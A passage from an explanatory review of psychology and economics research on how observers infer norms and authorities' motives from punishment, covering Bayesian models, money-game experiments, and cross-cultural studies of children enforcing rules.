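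Punishment taught people most about the act when they knew nothing about it and believed that the authority was just. Under those conditions, people in the first experiment rated a punished act about 1.3 points more wrong on a seven-point scale than one that the authority let pass. They rated a harshly punished act about 0.6 points more wrong than a mildly punished one. When the stories described the act as harmless, punishment changed people's minds very little.

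The 2025 paper's estimates imply that punishment by an authority who did not particularly care about justice still made a difference of about 0.7 points, a little over half as large as with a just authority. The paper therefore overstates its result when it reports that such punishment "failed to communicate wrongness". The 2023 study found a similar drop, and its participants were also much more likely to say they didn't know how wrong the act was if an unjust authority had punished it. People give such punishment less weight but don't ignore it, which is reasonable if even unjust authorities punish bad acts somewhat more often than harmless ones.

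People's opinion of the authority depended just as much on what they thought of the act. If they believed the act was wrong, they rated an authority who punished it as caring about 2.2 points more about justice than one who did nothing. If they believed it was harmless, the estimates imply that they rated the punishing authority about 1.5 points lower than the one who did nothing. For an act in between, harsh punishment improved the authority's reputation no more than mild punishment. Participants also suspected bias against the target when an authority punished a harmless act, and favouritism when an authority ignored a wrong one.

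In the 2023 study, people's opinion of the authority changed most when the authority left a very harmful act unpunished. Punishing such an act improved their opinion only a little, presumably because they expected it. A teacher who ignores a child being hit may therefore lose more authority than she could gain by stepping in. If children reason as these adults did, she also loses some of her ability to teach other rules.

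People learned more about the act from punishment when the authority was on good terms with the target, because they did not expect an ally to punish without cause. By the same logic, a competitor's decision not to punish was also informative. The effect was clear when the story gave no other information about the authority's motives or the act, and fell just short of statistical significance when the authority was described as just. Other children should therefore learn more when a teacher scolds her own son than when she scolds a boy she is known to dislike.

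Authorities who punished at a cost to themselves seemed less selfish and more interested in justice. Paying did not make the punished act look more wrong, but participants in the third experiment already had firm beliefs about the act, so there was little left for them to learn. The experiment therefore does not settle whether a bystander's sacrifice makes a punishment more informative about norms, as Chen and colleagues suggested. (The case of punishers who profit belongs with the money games, where Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, argue that material rewards for punishing muddy what it says about norms and motives.)

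### Does the model beat simpler explanations?

The researchers compared their model with simple statistical formulas that represent older theories. One set predicts people's inferences using only how much the punishment hurts the target, so harsher punishment always makes the act look worse by the same amount. Another set also uses what the punisher gains or loses. The researchers could tune each formula to the one judgement it predicts, whereas the Bayesian model has to predict all four with the same settings.

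The second and third experiments were the hardest test, because the researchers fixed the settings of all the models using only the first. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in belief, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| What people judged | Bayesian model | Harm to target | Harm to target and gain or loss to punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
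| Authority's concern for justice | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Authority's bias | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.49 |

The Bayesian model did best on all four, though the harm to the target alone already predicts judgements of wrongness and bias quite well. The alternative formulas are rather weak, because a formula that ignores people's prior beliefs will do badly in experiments designed to vary those beliefs. Even when the researchers added prior beliefs about each quantity to the formulas, the Bayesian model did better in the first experiment. But those formulas still could not let beliefs about the authority affect judgements of the act, which is the effect at issue. A looser statistical model that allowed this might do as well, though it would explain less.

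The model also missed two patterns. People thought that an authority cared more about justice in general if punishing left her worse off, and that she was more selfish if she punished unjustly, even if she gained nothing by it. Perhaps people don't separate selfishness from injustice as sharply as the model does.

The correlations compare averages over many participants, so they don't show that any one person makes a calculation like this. Some people may follow a rule of thumb such as "ignore unjust punishers" and others "harsh means bad", and their average could still look Bayesian. This hardly matters for predicting how a group will interpret a punishment, but it matters more for understanding how an individual adult or child reasons.

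### Why shared evidence can divide people

People who keep seeing the same punishments may or may not come to agree, depending on what they disagreed about at the start.

With the same invented numbers, two observers might each start 50 per cent sure that the punisher is fair, while one is 90 per cent sure that the act is wrong and the other only 10 per cent sure. After one punishment, the first observer is 51 per cent sure that the punisher is fair and the second is 22 per cent sure. If the same punisher punishes the act four times, and each decision is a separate piece of evidence, the first observer ends up 98 per cent sure that the act is wrong and 62 per cent sure that the punisher is fair. The second ends up at 36 and 23 per cent, so the two observers now disagree about the punisher as well as the act.

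Radkani and Saxe found much the same with real participants in their fourth experiment. Participants read that an authority had harshly punished four people for daxing on four consecutive days. Before that, 57 participants had read that daxing was harmful and wrong, 56 that it was harmless, and 52 only that the authority cared about justice.

The researchers then compared the groups in pairs, treating each pair as a society. Those who began by thinking daxing wrong and those who began by trusting the authority ended up agreeing that daxing was wrong and the authority was just. Those who began by thinking daxing wrong and those who thought it harmless were still two points apart on the act after four punishments, on a seven-point scale. They also came to differ by about 1.7 points on whether the authority cared about justice, although they had no reason to differ about that at first.

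These "societies" existed only in the analysis, and the participants never met. In real life people also talk, choose their news and take sides with friends, all of which might widen or narrow a gap, but a gap can form without any of these. The researchers give the example of American universities' response to student protests in the spring of 2024, where some people saw leaders defending norms of safe conduct and others saw bias against the protesters. Under their model, reasonable people could reach either view, though the researchers did not measure anybody's beliefs about those events.

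Participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about deference to authority and the wish to punish rule-breakers initially judged the authorities in the stories to be more just and the acts to be more wrong. In the model's simulations, further punishments maintained or widened these differences.

*How rational inference about authority debunking can curtail, sustain, or spread belief polarization* (Radkani, Landau-Wells and Saxe, 2024) applies the model to authorities who declare claims false, for instance claims about election fraud. The researchers simulated 243 pairs of groups that disagreed about a topic but agreed about the authority. After five declarations, only a minority of the pairs had converged. Most stayed divided about the topic, and some also became divided about the authority, which made it harder for the authority to persuade them about something new. The study had no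 human participants, and how often the groups converge depends on which starting beliefs the researchers chose to include.

The model can explain why people in the file-sharing study who shared music might ignore harsh sanctions, but not why such sanctions made them think file-sharing *less* unethical. In the 2025 experiments, punishment never had that effect, and the researchers say their model would produce it only if observers thought an authority might benefit from suppressing good acts. Some young people may have seen the music industry that way. A finding by Laetitia Mulder that the researchers also cite fits the model better, since severe punishment of academic cheating did not increase disapproval among students with little trust in their institution.

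### A norm or a personal wish

The model leaves out some simple explanations of a scolding. The teacher may hate seeing blocks on window sills. None of the three motives describes this very well, because she isn't biased against the boy and gains only some peace from scolding him. The model also doesn't allow for an authority who is sincere but mistaken. It assumes that a just authority responds to how wrong the act really is, so an observer who is certain that the act is harmless can only conclude that the punisher is unjust, biased or selfish. People often think that someone punished in good faith and got it wrong. If the researchers had offered participants that explanation, the split over the authority might have been smaller.

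Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, looked at how people separate norms from personal wishes. They propose that wishes belong to individuals, whereas a norm affects everyone in the same situation. Someone who carries a tray across a cafeteria may just be tidy, but if several unrelated people do it, a norm is a better explanation.

In one study, 200 American adults considered two stories, one in which Bailey could return a tray after a meal or leave it, and one in which Avery could hold on to a piece of crumpled paper or drop it in the street. They judged a norm more likely to exist if the character complied and less likely if not, so they inferred norms from conduct alone, without any sanction. In the second part of each story, an onlooker saw the character fail to comply and either said nothing or asked them to put it right. Learning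 that Avery had littered lowered people's estimate that there was a norm, and learning that the onlooker had asked Avery to pick up the litter, a mild sanction, raised it.

This fits the nursery example well, where the teacher's "No!" has to outweigh whatever the boy's act suggested. If a second teacher also said "No!", the first teacher's objection would be less likely to reflect only a personal quirk about window sills.

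Tan and Ong also compared several accounts of how people connect norms, wishes and acts. Participants thought a norm would change people's wishes, and would change what they did even if their wishes stayed the same. The version of the model with both connections fit people's judgements best on average (a correlation of 0.94), but only slightly better than the other versions that included both norms and wishes. In the tray story, a version without norms fit equally well. This is probably partly because many participants were already certain that people ought to return trays and not drop litter, so they had little to infer. Tan and Ong suggest that future studies use less familiar settings. Radkani and Saxe's villages are much less familiar, but each of their stories has only one authority, so they can't show how observers combine the reactions of several people.

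### Punishing to look trustworthy

Other researchers argue that third-party punishment is mainly a signal about the punisher. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) propose that a bystander pays to punish a selfish stranger because this shows others that she will not be selfish herself.

Punishing can signal trustworthiness only if trustworthy people lose less by it than cheats do. Otherwise cheats would punish too. Jordan and colleagues argue that trustworthy people usually do lose less. The conditions that make trustworthiness beneficial, such as a leader who rewards cooperation or neighbours who return favours, tend also to benefit people who discourage selfishness. Trustworthy people also have more partners, who can protect them if the wrongdoer retaliates.

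In one set of online games, a participant could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money, and a different participant then decided how much money to entrust to the first. People sent punishers 16 percentage points more of their money than they sent non-punishers, and punishers returned 8 percentage points more. When the first participant also had a chance to help someone directly, fewer of them punished (30 per cent instead of 41), and people sent punishers only 4 percentage points more than non-punishers. Punishers were also no longer more trustworthy than non-punishers, while helping was a strong signal of trustworthiness whether or not people could also punish.

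Later work supports the basic finding but suggests that punishing is a weaker signal of trustworthiness than helping. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, ran a similar game with 2,253 people. Bystanders spent more on punishing if their future partner would see it, and those who spent more were more trustworthy. But they spent even more on helping, and failing to help was a clearer sign of an untrustworthy person than failing to punish. The chance of being picked as a partner had no clear effect beyond that of being seen. Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, found that people who help without first checking what it will cost them are more trustworthy, but the same doesn't hold for people who punish.

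Observers' judgments also depend on whom the act harmed. In *Why we don't always punish*, Heffner and FeldmanHall (2019) found that people would rather deal with a third party who had punished than with a victim who had punished, though most preferred third parties who compensated the victim instead. Radkani and Saxe's model does not yet distinguish victims from bystanders.

Punishment is probably evidence of an injunctive norm even when bystanders punish to improve their image, because punishing makes someone look good only if the audience disapproves of the act. In the imaginary villages, authorities who punished harmless acts looked biased and unjust. Somebody who wants to impress others will therefore punish acts that she thinks they condemn, even if she doesn't care about the acts herself. In the games of Jordan and colleagues, however, everyone already knew that refusing to share was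 selfish, so observers had nothing to learn about the act.

Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2022), in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, combine the two ideas from the punisher's perspective. Their punisher weighs the direct consequences of punishing, as in the later model, and what an audience will infer about her. If she wants to seem unselfish, she should be more willing to punish when it costs her more, and less willing when she is offered a small payment for it. With hand-chosen parameters, the model reproduced patterns from earlier experiments, including the finding that people punish less after they have had a chance to help. They ran no new experiment and found no earlier one that varied only the cost of punishing.

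The audience in this model assumes, a little naively, that punishers are not thinking about their audience. Real observers often suspect that a punisher is showing off, and they should then give her less credit. The model doesn't address how much less they should learn about the act, since its audience infers only the punisher's motives.

*Children's Third-Party Punishment Reveals a Genuine Concern for Fairness and Justice*, a 2026 review, concludes that young children give up resources to punish wrongdoers even when they have nothing to gain, and that strategic motives appear only later. This is evidence against the idea that young children punish in order to look good. It is weaker evidence against the model of Jordan and colleagues, which concerns why punishing benefits the punisher in the long run. People could have evolved, or learned, to punish sincerely because sincere punishers earned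 trust.

### From online adults to children

All the participants in these modelling studies were adults who went online to answer questions about written or illustrated scenarios or to play short games. Radkani and Saxe's participants had no reason to fear Paji or wish to please him, and nothing happened to them if they misjudged daxing. They also had to rate the authority's justice, bias and selfishness each time, which may have prompted them to consider motives they would have ignored if they had simply seen someone get told off.

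The 2023 study asked how morally wrong the act was "in this society". Participants could answer without accepting the rule themselves, as in the experiments on alien planets. The model tracks how strongly observers believe that a norm exists. The researchers assume that this belief leads people to comply voluntarily, but they did not measure whether participants behaved differently afterwards.

None of these studies tested the model with children, and Radkani and Saxe list that among the open questions, along with whether adults in other societies reason the same way. In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), a news article about the work, Saxe suggests that a toddler whose parent gives her a time-out for biting a sibling may think the punishment unfair, because biting seemed reasonable in a squabble, and so miss the lesson. That is a plausible guess about the punished child, but it isn't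 evidence about what a child learns from watching.

In the experiment where an adult doll punished the victim of an attack, four-year-olds were willing to disagree with the punisher when they already knew better. Observers in the model must also learn less about an unfamiliar act when they have reason to distrust the person punishing it.

Researchers could test this with the window sill example. Children would first see one teacher scold only children who had done something wrong, and another scold everybody, including a child sitting quietly. Each teacher would then scold a puppet for an unfamiliar act and leave, and a second puppet would do the same act. Children who consider how fair the punisher is should protest more when the fair teacher did the scolding, while children who only copy scoldings should protest equally in both cases.

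## Money games: whether watching punishment changes what people do

The adults who read about Paji and Tudo said how wrong they thought daxing was, but they never had to give anything up because of it. To find out whether punishment changes behaviour as well as opinions, researchers need people to make a choice that involves a sacrifice. Economists do this with money games, and the simplest is the dictator game. One player, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to give to a second player, the receiver, who has no say.

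In the version with third-party punishment, another player sees the split and can pay her own money to take a larger amount from the dictator. Neither she nor the receiver gets what the dictator loses, so she has no financial reason to punish. Players are anonymous, and the instructions usually avoid words like "dictator" and "punish", which might hint at how players should behave.

Most players already think it selfish to keep all the money, so the games can't easily show whether watching punishment teaches a new norm. They can show whether it strengthens an existing norm or makes people think that others follow it. They can more easily separate fear of a penalty from other effects, because the researcher decides whether anybody can punish the observer.

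### Sharing under threat

Children divide things more fairly when they risk punishment themselves. In *Third-party punishment promotes fairness in children* (Martin, Martin and McAuliffe, 2021), 121 children aged six to nine chose between a fairer and a less fair way of dividing things with a partner. In one condition, a third party punished children who chose the less fair option. In another, the third party only watched, and in a baseline condition there was no third party. Punishment made children, especially the younger ones, fairer than in either of the other conditions.

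So the children were not just trying to look good in front of somebody. But a child who has been punished for an unfair choice may choose fairly next time to avoid being punished again, whatever she thinks about fairness.

Punishment works on even younger children. In *The roots of cooperation*, Bašić, Bindra and colleagues had 929 children aged three to six play a repeated cooperation game. Third-party punishment more than doubled cooperation. Letting children respond to how a partner had treated them, or had treated others, did not increase cooperation overall.

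Lergetporer, Angerer and colleagues (2014) ran the most informative of these experiments, reported in *Third party punishment increases cooperation in children through (misaligned) expectations*. They tested 1,120 children aged seven to eleven in the Italian city of Meran, using a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. Each child had two tokens, which she could exchange for sweets and small presents, and either kept them or passed them to her partner. The researchers doubled any tokens that a child passed. Two children who both passed got four tokens each, and two who both kept got two each. If only one passed, she got nothing and her partner got six.

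Of the 554 children who played without an observer, 25 per cent passed their tokens. The other 566 knew that a child from another school could spend a token to wipe out their earnings if they kept their tokens, and 58 per cent of them passed.

The researchers also asked the children what they expected others to do, and gave them a token for each correct guess. The threat of punishment worked because the children overestimated it. They expected a punishment for keeping in 51 per cent of cases, but fewer than 10 per cent of observers were willing to punish. Based on the youngest group's expectations, passing was worth 2.70 tokens on average and keeping 2.17. Based on what other children actually did, passing was worth 2.42 and keeping 4.09.

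The threat of punishment also made children trust each other more. With an observer, 64 per cent expected their partner to cooperate, compared with 51 per cent without one. Lergetporer and colleagues found that children who expected their partner to cooperate were about 42 percentage points more likely to cooperate themselves, and those who expected punishment were about 38 points more likely to do so. They describe these two influences as equally strong.

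However, the threat raised the share of children who expected cooperation by only 13 percentage points, while about half of the children expected punishment, which was impossible without an observer. By a rough calculation, expecting punishment accounts for about 19 points of the 33-point rise in cooperation (0.51 × 38), and expecting a cooperative partner for about 5 (0.13 × 42). These figures are only a guide because they are based on correlations, but they suggest that fear of losing the tokens caused most of the rise.

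When the same children played again without an observer, only 20 per cent cooperated, which was not reliably different from the rate among children who had never had an observer. If the threat had persuaded them that keeping the tokens was wrong, at least some of the improvement should have lasted.

The drop is hard to interpret because children also expected much less cooperation from their partners once the observers had gone. Under Cristina Bicchieri's definition of a norm, a child could believe that partners ought to share and still keep her tokens because she no longer trusted her partner.

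More importantly, nobody in this experiment watched a punishment. The children learned what had happened only three months later, when they collected their presents. Until then, they knew that someone could punish them but not whether any child had thought their choice worth punishing. An observer might infer a norm from learning that someone thought a choice worth punishing.

Adults also cooperate less once the threat of punishment is gone. *Third-Party Punishment or Compensation?* describes research by Laetitia Mulder and colleagues in which players decided how much to contribute to a common pot. Contributions rose when the researchers added third-party punishment and fell when they withdrew it.

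### A victim's rebuke and a bystander's

Chen and colleagues tested their argument about victims and bystanders in two experiments where observers made their own choice and nobody could punish them for it.

In the first experiment, 122 students at Zhejiang University in China read about a dictator who had 100 points, worth 10 yuan (about $1.50), and gave 20 to the receiver. They then saw a message to the dictator: "You are selfish. You shouldn't think only of yourself." Half read that the receiver had sent it, and half that an uninvolved third player had. After about ten minutes of unrelated questions, the students played a dictator game themselves, in which they could give away up to 50 points. They played anonymously and could not be punished.

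Before choosing, the students estimated how many points other students would give and how many points other students would think a dictator should give. The first estimate measures the descriptive norm each student believed in, and the second measures the injunctive norm.

The second experiment tested 120 first-year students, with a fine as the sanction. Students read that dictators could split 10 yuan equally or keep eight, and that the receiver (or a third player) could pay one yuan to take three from a dictator who kept eight. The researchers told them that most receivers, or most third players, had paid to do this. The students then decided how many of ten lottery tickets to give away, up to five. This table shows the average number of tickets they gave away.

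| What students estimated or did | Experiment 1: victim rebuked | Experiment 1: bystander rebuked | Experiment 2: victims fined | Experiment 2: bystanders fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What others would give | 25.6 | 29.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| What others think one should give | 28.0 | 31.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| What the student gave | 31.5 | 37.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

All six differences between victims and bystanders were statistically significant and moderate in size, at around 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations.

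Fear of punishment does not explain these results well, because nobody could punish the students. Any vague worry that remained should have affected both groups, and it might even have been stronger among those who had read about victims, since victims usually punish more harshly. The students also cannot simply have wanted to please the researchers, because both groups in the first experiment read the same rebuke and only its sender differed.

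A possible problem with the first experiment, though, is that the third player's payment may have suggested a fair share to students in the bystander group. The receiver had received no points, but the third player they read about had received 50, exactly half of what the dictator had. The second experiment also gave the third player a fixed payment.

A bigger limitation is that neither experiment included students who saw an unfair split go unpunished. Without them, we can't tell whether a bystander's punishment made students more generous or a victim's punishment made them less generous. A victim's complaint draws attention to a selfish act, and the students may have concluded mainly that such acts are common.

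### Did beliefs about norms change what people gave?

Chen and colleagues used a mediation analysis to test whether beliefs about norms explain the difference in giving. In the first experiment, students who had read a bystander's rebuke expected others to give 3.64 points more than the other group expected. Students gave 0.99 points more for each extra point they expected others to give, after controlling for who had sent the rebuke and what they thought others approved of. Multiplying the two figures gives about 3.6 points, nearly two-thirds of the 5.6-point difference in giving.

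The same calculation for the injunctive norm gives 3.96 × 0.08, or about 0.3 points, which did not differ reliably from zero. The students seem to have given more because they thought others gave more, and what they thought others approved of hardly mattered.

If so, the students learned something closer to "most people share" than to "people ought to share". That would be an odd result for a theory that punishment matters because it expresses disapproval. Chen and colleagues suggest that people follow injunctive norms largely to win approval, and the students' choices were anonymous. They think these norms may matter more when people decide in public.

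The evidence for this pattern is weaker in the second experiment. Beliefs about what others would give accounted for 0.11 of the 0.44-ticket difference (plausible range 0.01 to 0.30), and beliefs about what others approved of accounted for 0.06 (0.00 to 0.23). The ranges largely overlap, so the experiment gives little reason to think that one belief mattered and the other didn't.

A mediation analysis also can't show that beliefs caused generosity. The researchers randomly chose which rebuke each student read, so we can conclude that the rebuke affected both beliefs and giving, but they did not randomly assign the beliefs. A student who had already decided to give 40 points might guess that others would too, which would produce the same correlation.

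In the second experiment, the researchers also asked students how many tickets they themselves thought a dictator should give. This is the closest either experiment comes to measuring whether students accepted a rule. Students who named a higher number gave more, but Chen and colleagues do not report whether the two groups' answers differed. Their experiments show that observers' behaviour can change even when the observers face no threat, which the experiments with children do not show. It remains unclear whether the students had come to accept a stricter rule or were following what they thought was usual.

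### Punishers who profit

If observers learn from bystanders' punishment because bystanders seem to have nothing to gain, they should learn less when punishers profit. Xiao (2013), in *Profit-seeking punishment corrupts norm obedience*, found that when people knew enforcers could make money by punishing, they no longer took punishment as a sign that somebody had violated a norm, and it influenced their behaviour much less.

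Alam and Rai studied how people respond to a punisher who may profit from punishing them. In their first experiment, 950 Americans each had $20 and either kept it all or gave half to a receiver. Some played without a punisher. Others knew that a third player could take $5 or $10 from them whether or not they shared, and some of these also knew that the third player would get a bonus for doing so. Judging by the receivers' average earnings, about 58 per cent shared when there was no punisher, 59 per cent with an unpaid punisher and 49 per cent with a paid one.

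Surprisingly, an unpaid punisher made no difference here, although an observer more than doubled cooperation among the children in Meran. The fines may have been too small to have an effect. A player who kept $20 and lost $10 still had $10, the same as a player who shared and paid no fine. The children in Meran could lose everything, but only if they kept their tokens.

The drop with paid punishers is harder to explain by the size of the fines. In the second experiment, 668 people played 12 rounds, some as punishers. Punishers with a five-cent bonus fined 72 per cent of players who kept the money and 23 per cent of those who shared it, compared with 51 and 8 per cent for unpaid punishers.

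At these rates, with a $10 fine, keeping the money would leave a player about $5.70 better off if the punisher was unpaid and $5.10 better off if the punisher was paid. Keeping the money was therefore slightly less attractive with paid punishers, but sharing still fell, starting in the first round with a paid punisher, before anyone had been fined.

In the third experiment, a computer program fined every player who kept the money and nobody who shared it, so all 994 players ended each round with $10 whether or not they shared. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but it stayed lower among players who believed that their punisher was paid. If people learned only from the consequences of their own choices, this gap should have shrunk, but there was no sign that it did.

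Alam and Rai's explanation is that payment hides the punisher's motives, so players can no longer be sure that a fair person will escape a fine or that the situation calls for fairness. The first worry is a fear of being fined, and only the second is about a norm.

In their fourth experiment, with 1,011 people, Alam and Rai changed the rules so that punishers could fine only players who kept everything. More people shared, and paid punishers no longer did worse than unpaid ones. This suggests that fear of an unfair fine was an important part of the problem. But Alam and Rai acknowledge that players can also learn from such a rule what the fines are for, so the change could have worked by making the norm clearer.

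More direct evidence about norms came from another 403 people, who were asked what the purpose of the game was. Among those who imagined a paid punisher, 72 per cent said it was to make as much money as possible rather than to reach a fair outcome, compared with 53 per cent of those who imagined an unpaid punisher. People who imagined a paid punisher trusted the punisher only slightly less, and the difference was not statistically significant. Payment may therefore have changed what kind of situation people thought they were in more than it changed their opinion of the punisher.

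People did not foresee that receivers would earn least with a paid punisher. When 399 participants in the receiver's role were given a choice, 42.5 per cent chose a paid punisher, 24.5 per cent an unpaid one and 33 per cent none. In a separate group, 63 per cent expected receivers to earn more with a paid punisher. Alam and Rai suggest that ticket quotas and similar incentives for police may undermine cooperation with the law for the same reasons. However, their participants were all Americans playing anonymous games, and police have other ways to show the purpose of their fines.

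The players in the first four experiments could be punished themselves, but none of them watched someone else pay a fine. A natural next step would be to use Chen and colleagues' method and have students read about a fine imposed by a paid or an unpaid bystander, then share money where nobody can punish them.

### Learning to punish from somebody else

Observers can also learn how to treat people who break norms, and the objection about fear applies less here. Punishing usually costs the punisher money, so someone who starts punishing after seeing others do it is unlikely to be protecting herself.

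FeldmanHall, Otto and Phelps (2018), in *Learning moral values*, found that people who had learned about another person's desire to punish unfair splits became more punitive themselves, both in the laboratory and online. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, asked whether people would also learn to punish splits that favoured them. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both players with nothing, so the second player gives up her own share to punish the first.

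People often reject proposals that give them much less than the proposer but seldom reject those that give them much more. Children begin to object to getting less than others around age four, and to getting more around age eight.

In the first experiment, 200 Americans responded to proposals that gave them between 10 and 90 per cent of the money. They then played 100 rounds on behalf of another player, called the teacher. After each decision, they found out whether the teacher would have preferred to accept or reject. One teacher usually wanted to reject proposals that gave the teacher less than half, while the other wanted to reject unequal proposals regardless of who got more. Finally, participants played for themselves again.

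Participants who had played for the teacher who disliked all inequality became more willing to reject proposals in their own favour. Their rejection rate rose about 10 percentage points more than that of the other teacher's group for 70 to 30 splits, and about 15 points more for 90 to 10 splits. They also came to rate these splits as less fair, by about one point on a seven-point scale.

### Learning answers or learning preferences

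Zhang and colleagues compared two main accounts of how participants learned what the teacher wanted. In the first, reinforcement learning, people learn the value of each action from its results. A participant starts with a value for accepting and a value for rejecting each kind of proposal. After each choice, the value of the chosen action changes like this:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

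The reward is 1 if the teacher would have made the same choice and 0 if not. If the value of rejecting a certain split starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, the value rises to 0.6 after one rejection that the teacher agrees with, and to 0.68 after a second. The participant becomes more likely to reject that split, but learns nothing about any other split.

In the second account, preference inference, participants work out what kind of person the teacher is. The model borrows a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, on which accepting a proposal is worth

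own share − envy × (shortfall compared with the other player) − guilt × (excess over the other player)

Envy is the weight the teacher gives to having less, and guilt is the weight the teacher gives to having more. Rejecting has a value of zero, so the teacher rejects if the total value of accepting is negative.

For example, if the teacher rejects a 70–30 split in her favour, then 70 − guilt × 40 must be below zero, so guilt must be greater than 1.75. A participant who had guessed a lower figure revises it upwards. For a 90–10 split, the total is 90 − guilt × 80, which is negative for any guilt above 1.125. The participant can therefore work out that the teacher should reject this split too, without hearing her opinion of it.

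A second experiment tested that prediction with another 200 people, who received no feedback on the most unequal proposals. Participants whose teacher disliked a moderate advantage still began to reject 90–10 splits in their own favour more often, and their rejection rate rose about 12 percentage points more than the other group's. In both experiments, the preference model also best fitted the choices participants made on the teacher's behalf, even when compared with a reinforcement learning model that applied feedback on one proposal to similar ones.

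These results suggest that participants did not memorise a list of answers. Like Hardecker and Tomasello's three-year-olds, and unlike their two-year-olds, they generalised to cases where they had not seen anyone react.

The model comparison used only the rounds that participants played for the teacher, so it explains how they learned the teacher's preferences but not why they adopted them afterwards. A model with fixed preferences and no learning also beat the three simplest reinforcement models. Participants probably arrived with organised ideas about fairness and only had to adjust them, which a small child facing an unfamiliar rule could not do.

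The journal that published the study, *eLife*, called the evidence for its main claims "incomplete". Both groups had a teacher with definite views, so the groups might differ because one teacher made participants feel less guilty about getting more. Zhang and colleagues accept that they need a control group with no feedback or an indifferent teacher, but point out that an indifferent teacher had little effect in their earlier study. Also, in the first experiment, only the group whose teacher disliked favourable splits noticeably changed how often it rejected them, which is hard to explain if the difference came entirely from changes in the other group.

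It is less clear that participants learned a norm. They practised on one person's behalf for 100 rounds and received a correction after each mistake, which is more like learning a boss's wishes than watching someone else be scolded. Some may have continued out of habit. They also saw the teacher's fairness ratings during practice, so their own ratings may have changed partly because of how they had learned to use the scale.

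It is still striking that adults adopted such an unusual preference, since rejecting a generous proposal also takes money from the person who made it. But they probably had no strong objection to sharing more equally, whereas the four-year-olds who resisted the adult doll's example in Kenward and Östh's experiment had a firm view about who deserved punishment.

### How common punishment is

People may also punish because many others do. *Conditional punishment* (Li, Molleman and van Dolder, 2020) tested this with 999 people who each played one round of a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, they earned 18 points each. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 25 and left the cooperator with 9. Players could then spend up to 10 points to punish a partner who had defected, and each point spent took three from the partner.

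Before they knew the outcome, participants said how much they would punish in a range of situations. For half of them, the situations differed in how many people in an earlier group had cooperated, and for the other half, in how severely people in that group had punished. The earlier group had no effect on anyone's earnings.

Many participants never punished, and many others punished equally in every situation. Those in the second group who had cooperated themselves most often spent 8 points on punishment, which left both players with one point (25 − 24 and 9 − 8). These people may have cared more about not ending up behind than about enforcing a rule.

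Others decided how much to punish based on what the earlier group had done. Those whom Li and colleagues call conformist punishers spent an average of 0.8 points on punishment if the earlier group had not punished at all, and 6.5 if it had punished as much as possible. Those they call norm enforcers spent 1.6 points if almost nobody in the earlier group had cooperated, and 6.3 if almost everybody had.

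Participants saw all the situations side by side, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. But they were deciding how to spend their own earnings and could have spent nothing. Conformist punishers might have taken other people's punishments as evidence that defecting was wrong, or they might just have done what was usual. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because participants learned how much others had punished but not why.

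Li and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out what would happen if such people met repeatedly. In the simplest version, people cooperate if they think that more than half of the others would punish a defector. Conformists punish if they think that more than half of the others punish, and norm enforcers punish if they think that more than half cooperate. In the long run, cooperation wins if

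share who always punish + ½ × (share of norm enforcers + share of conformists) > ½

If 30 per cent of people always punish, for example, more than 40 per cent must be norm enforcers or conformists. Norm enforcers help to sustain cooperation but do little to start it, because they punish only once most people cooperate. Conformists can help to start it, because they punish once enough others do, even if few people cooperate yet. But they stop as soon as they think most others have stopped, so they will not punish in a place where people rarely see anyone punished.

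## Different societies and everyday life: how much enforcement there is to learn from

Some people punish only where they think others do, and they stop if they rarely see it happen. How much people learn from sanctions must therefore depend partly on how many there are to see, which may vary a good deal from place to place. Most of the children in the experiments so far lived in Europe or North America, but several teams have each run one experiment across very different societies.

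### Correcting another child

Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2021), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, tested 376 children aged five to eight. The children came from three cities (La Plata in Argentina, Leipzig in Germany and Pune in India) and five rural groups (the Hai||om in Namibia, the Kikuyu and Samburu in Kenya, the Quechua in Bolivia and the Wichí in Argentina).

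Half of the children learned to sort wooden blocks onto two sticks by colour, and half learned to sort them by shape. On a later day, one child played while another who had learned the same rule watched. The watching child then got a new partner who had learned the other rule. Neither child knew that their rules differed, so the new partner seemed to be getting the game wrong. Unlike the puppet in the standard protest experiments, this partner was a real child who had good reason to think she was right.

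Children who were watching intervened about three and a half times as often when the partner followed the other rule. The reported averages imply roughly ten interventions per child in a single game. Estimated intervention rates were higher with these partners in all eight societies, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped in Leipzig.

Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected more correction in the cities, because people in small communities can rely on reputation to keep each other in line and hunter-gatherer groups tend to tolerate disobedient children. Instead, Hai||om children, whose community settled only recently, corrected their partners most, and Leipzig children corrected theirs least. The researchers suggest that the set-up resembled the way Hai||om children usually play, in groups without adults and often roughly. Because many of the earlier puppet experiments tested German children,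 children elsewhere may be readier to correct each other than those experiments suggest.

So in all these places other children are a likely source of corrections, at least in games. But children worded their corrections differently, which affects what a bystander could learn. In the five rural groups, they mostly said things like "No" or "Don't do it", and much less often stated the rule ("You should put red on red"). In the cities, they did both about equally. A bystander who hears only "No" can learn that somebody objects, but not what the right way would be.

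But children in most places used their hands and faces at least as much as words, and Hai||om children clearly used them more. A child who moves a red block from the wrong stick to the right one shows a bystander the rule about as well as a sentence could, so bystanders don't necessarily get less information where children state fewer rules.

Children mentioned punishment, rewards or adults in charge too rarely for the researchers to analyse these mentions. A bystander would therefore have had little reason to expect any penalty other than being told off by another five-year-old.

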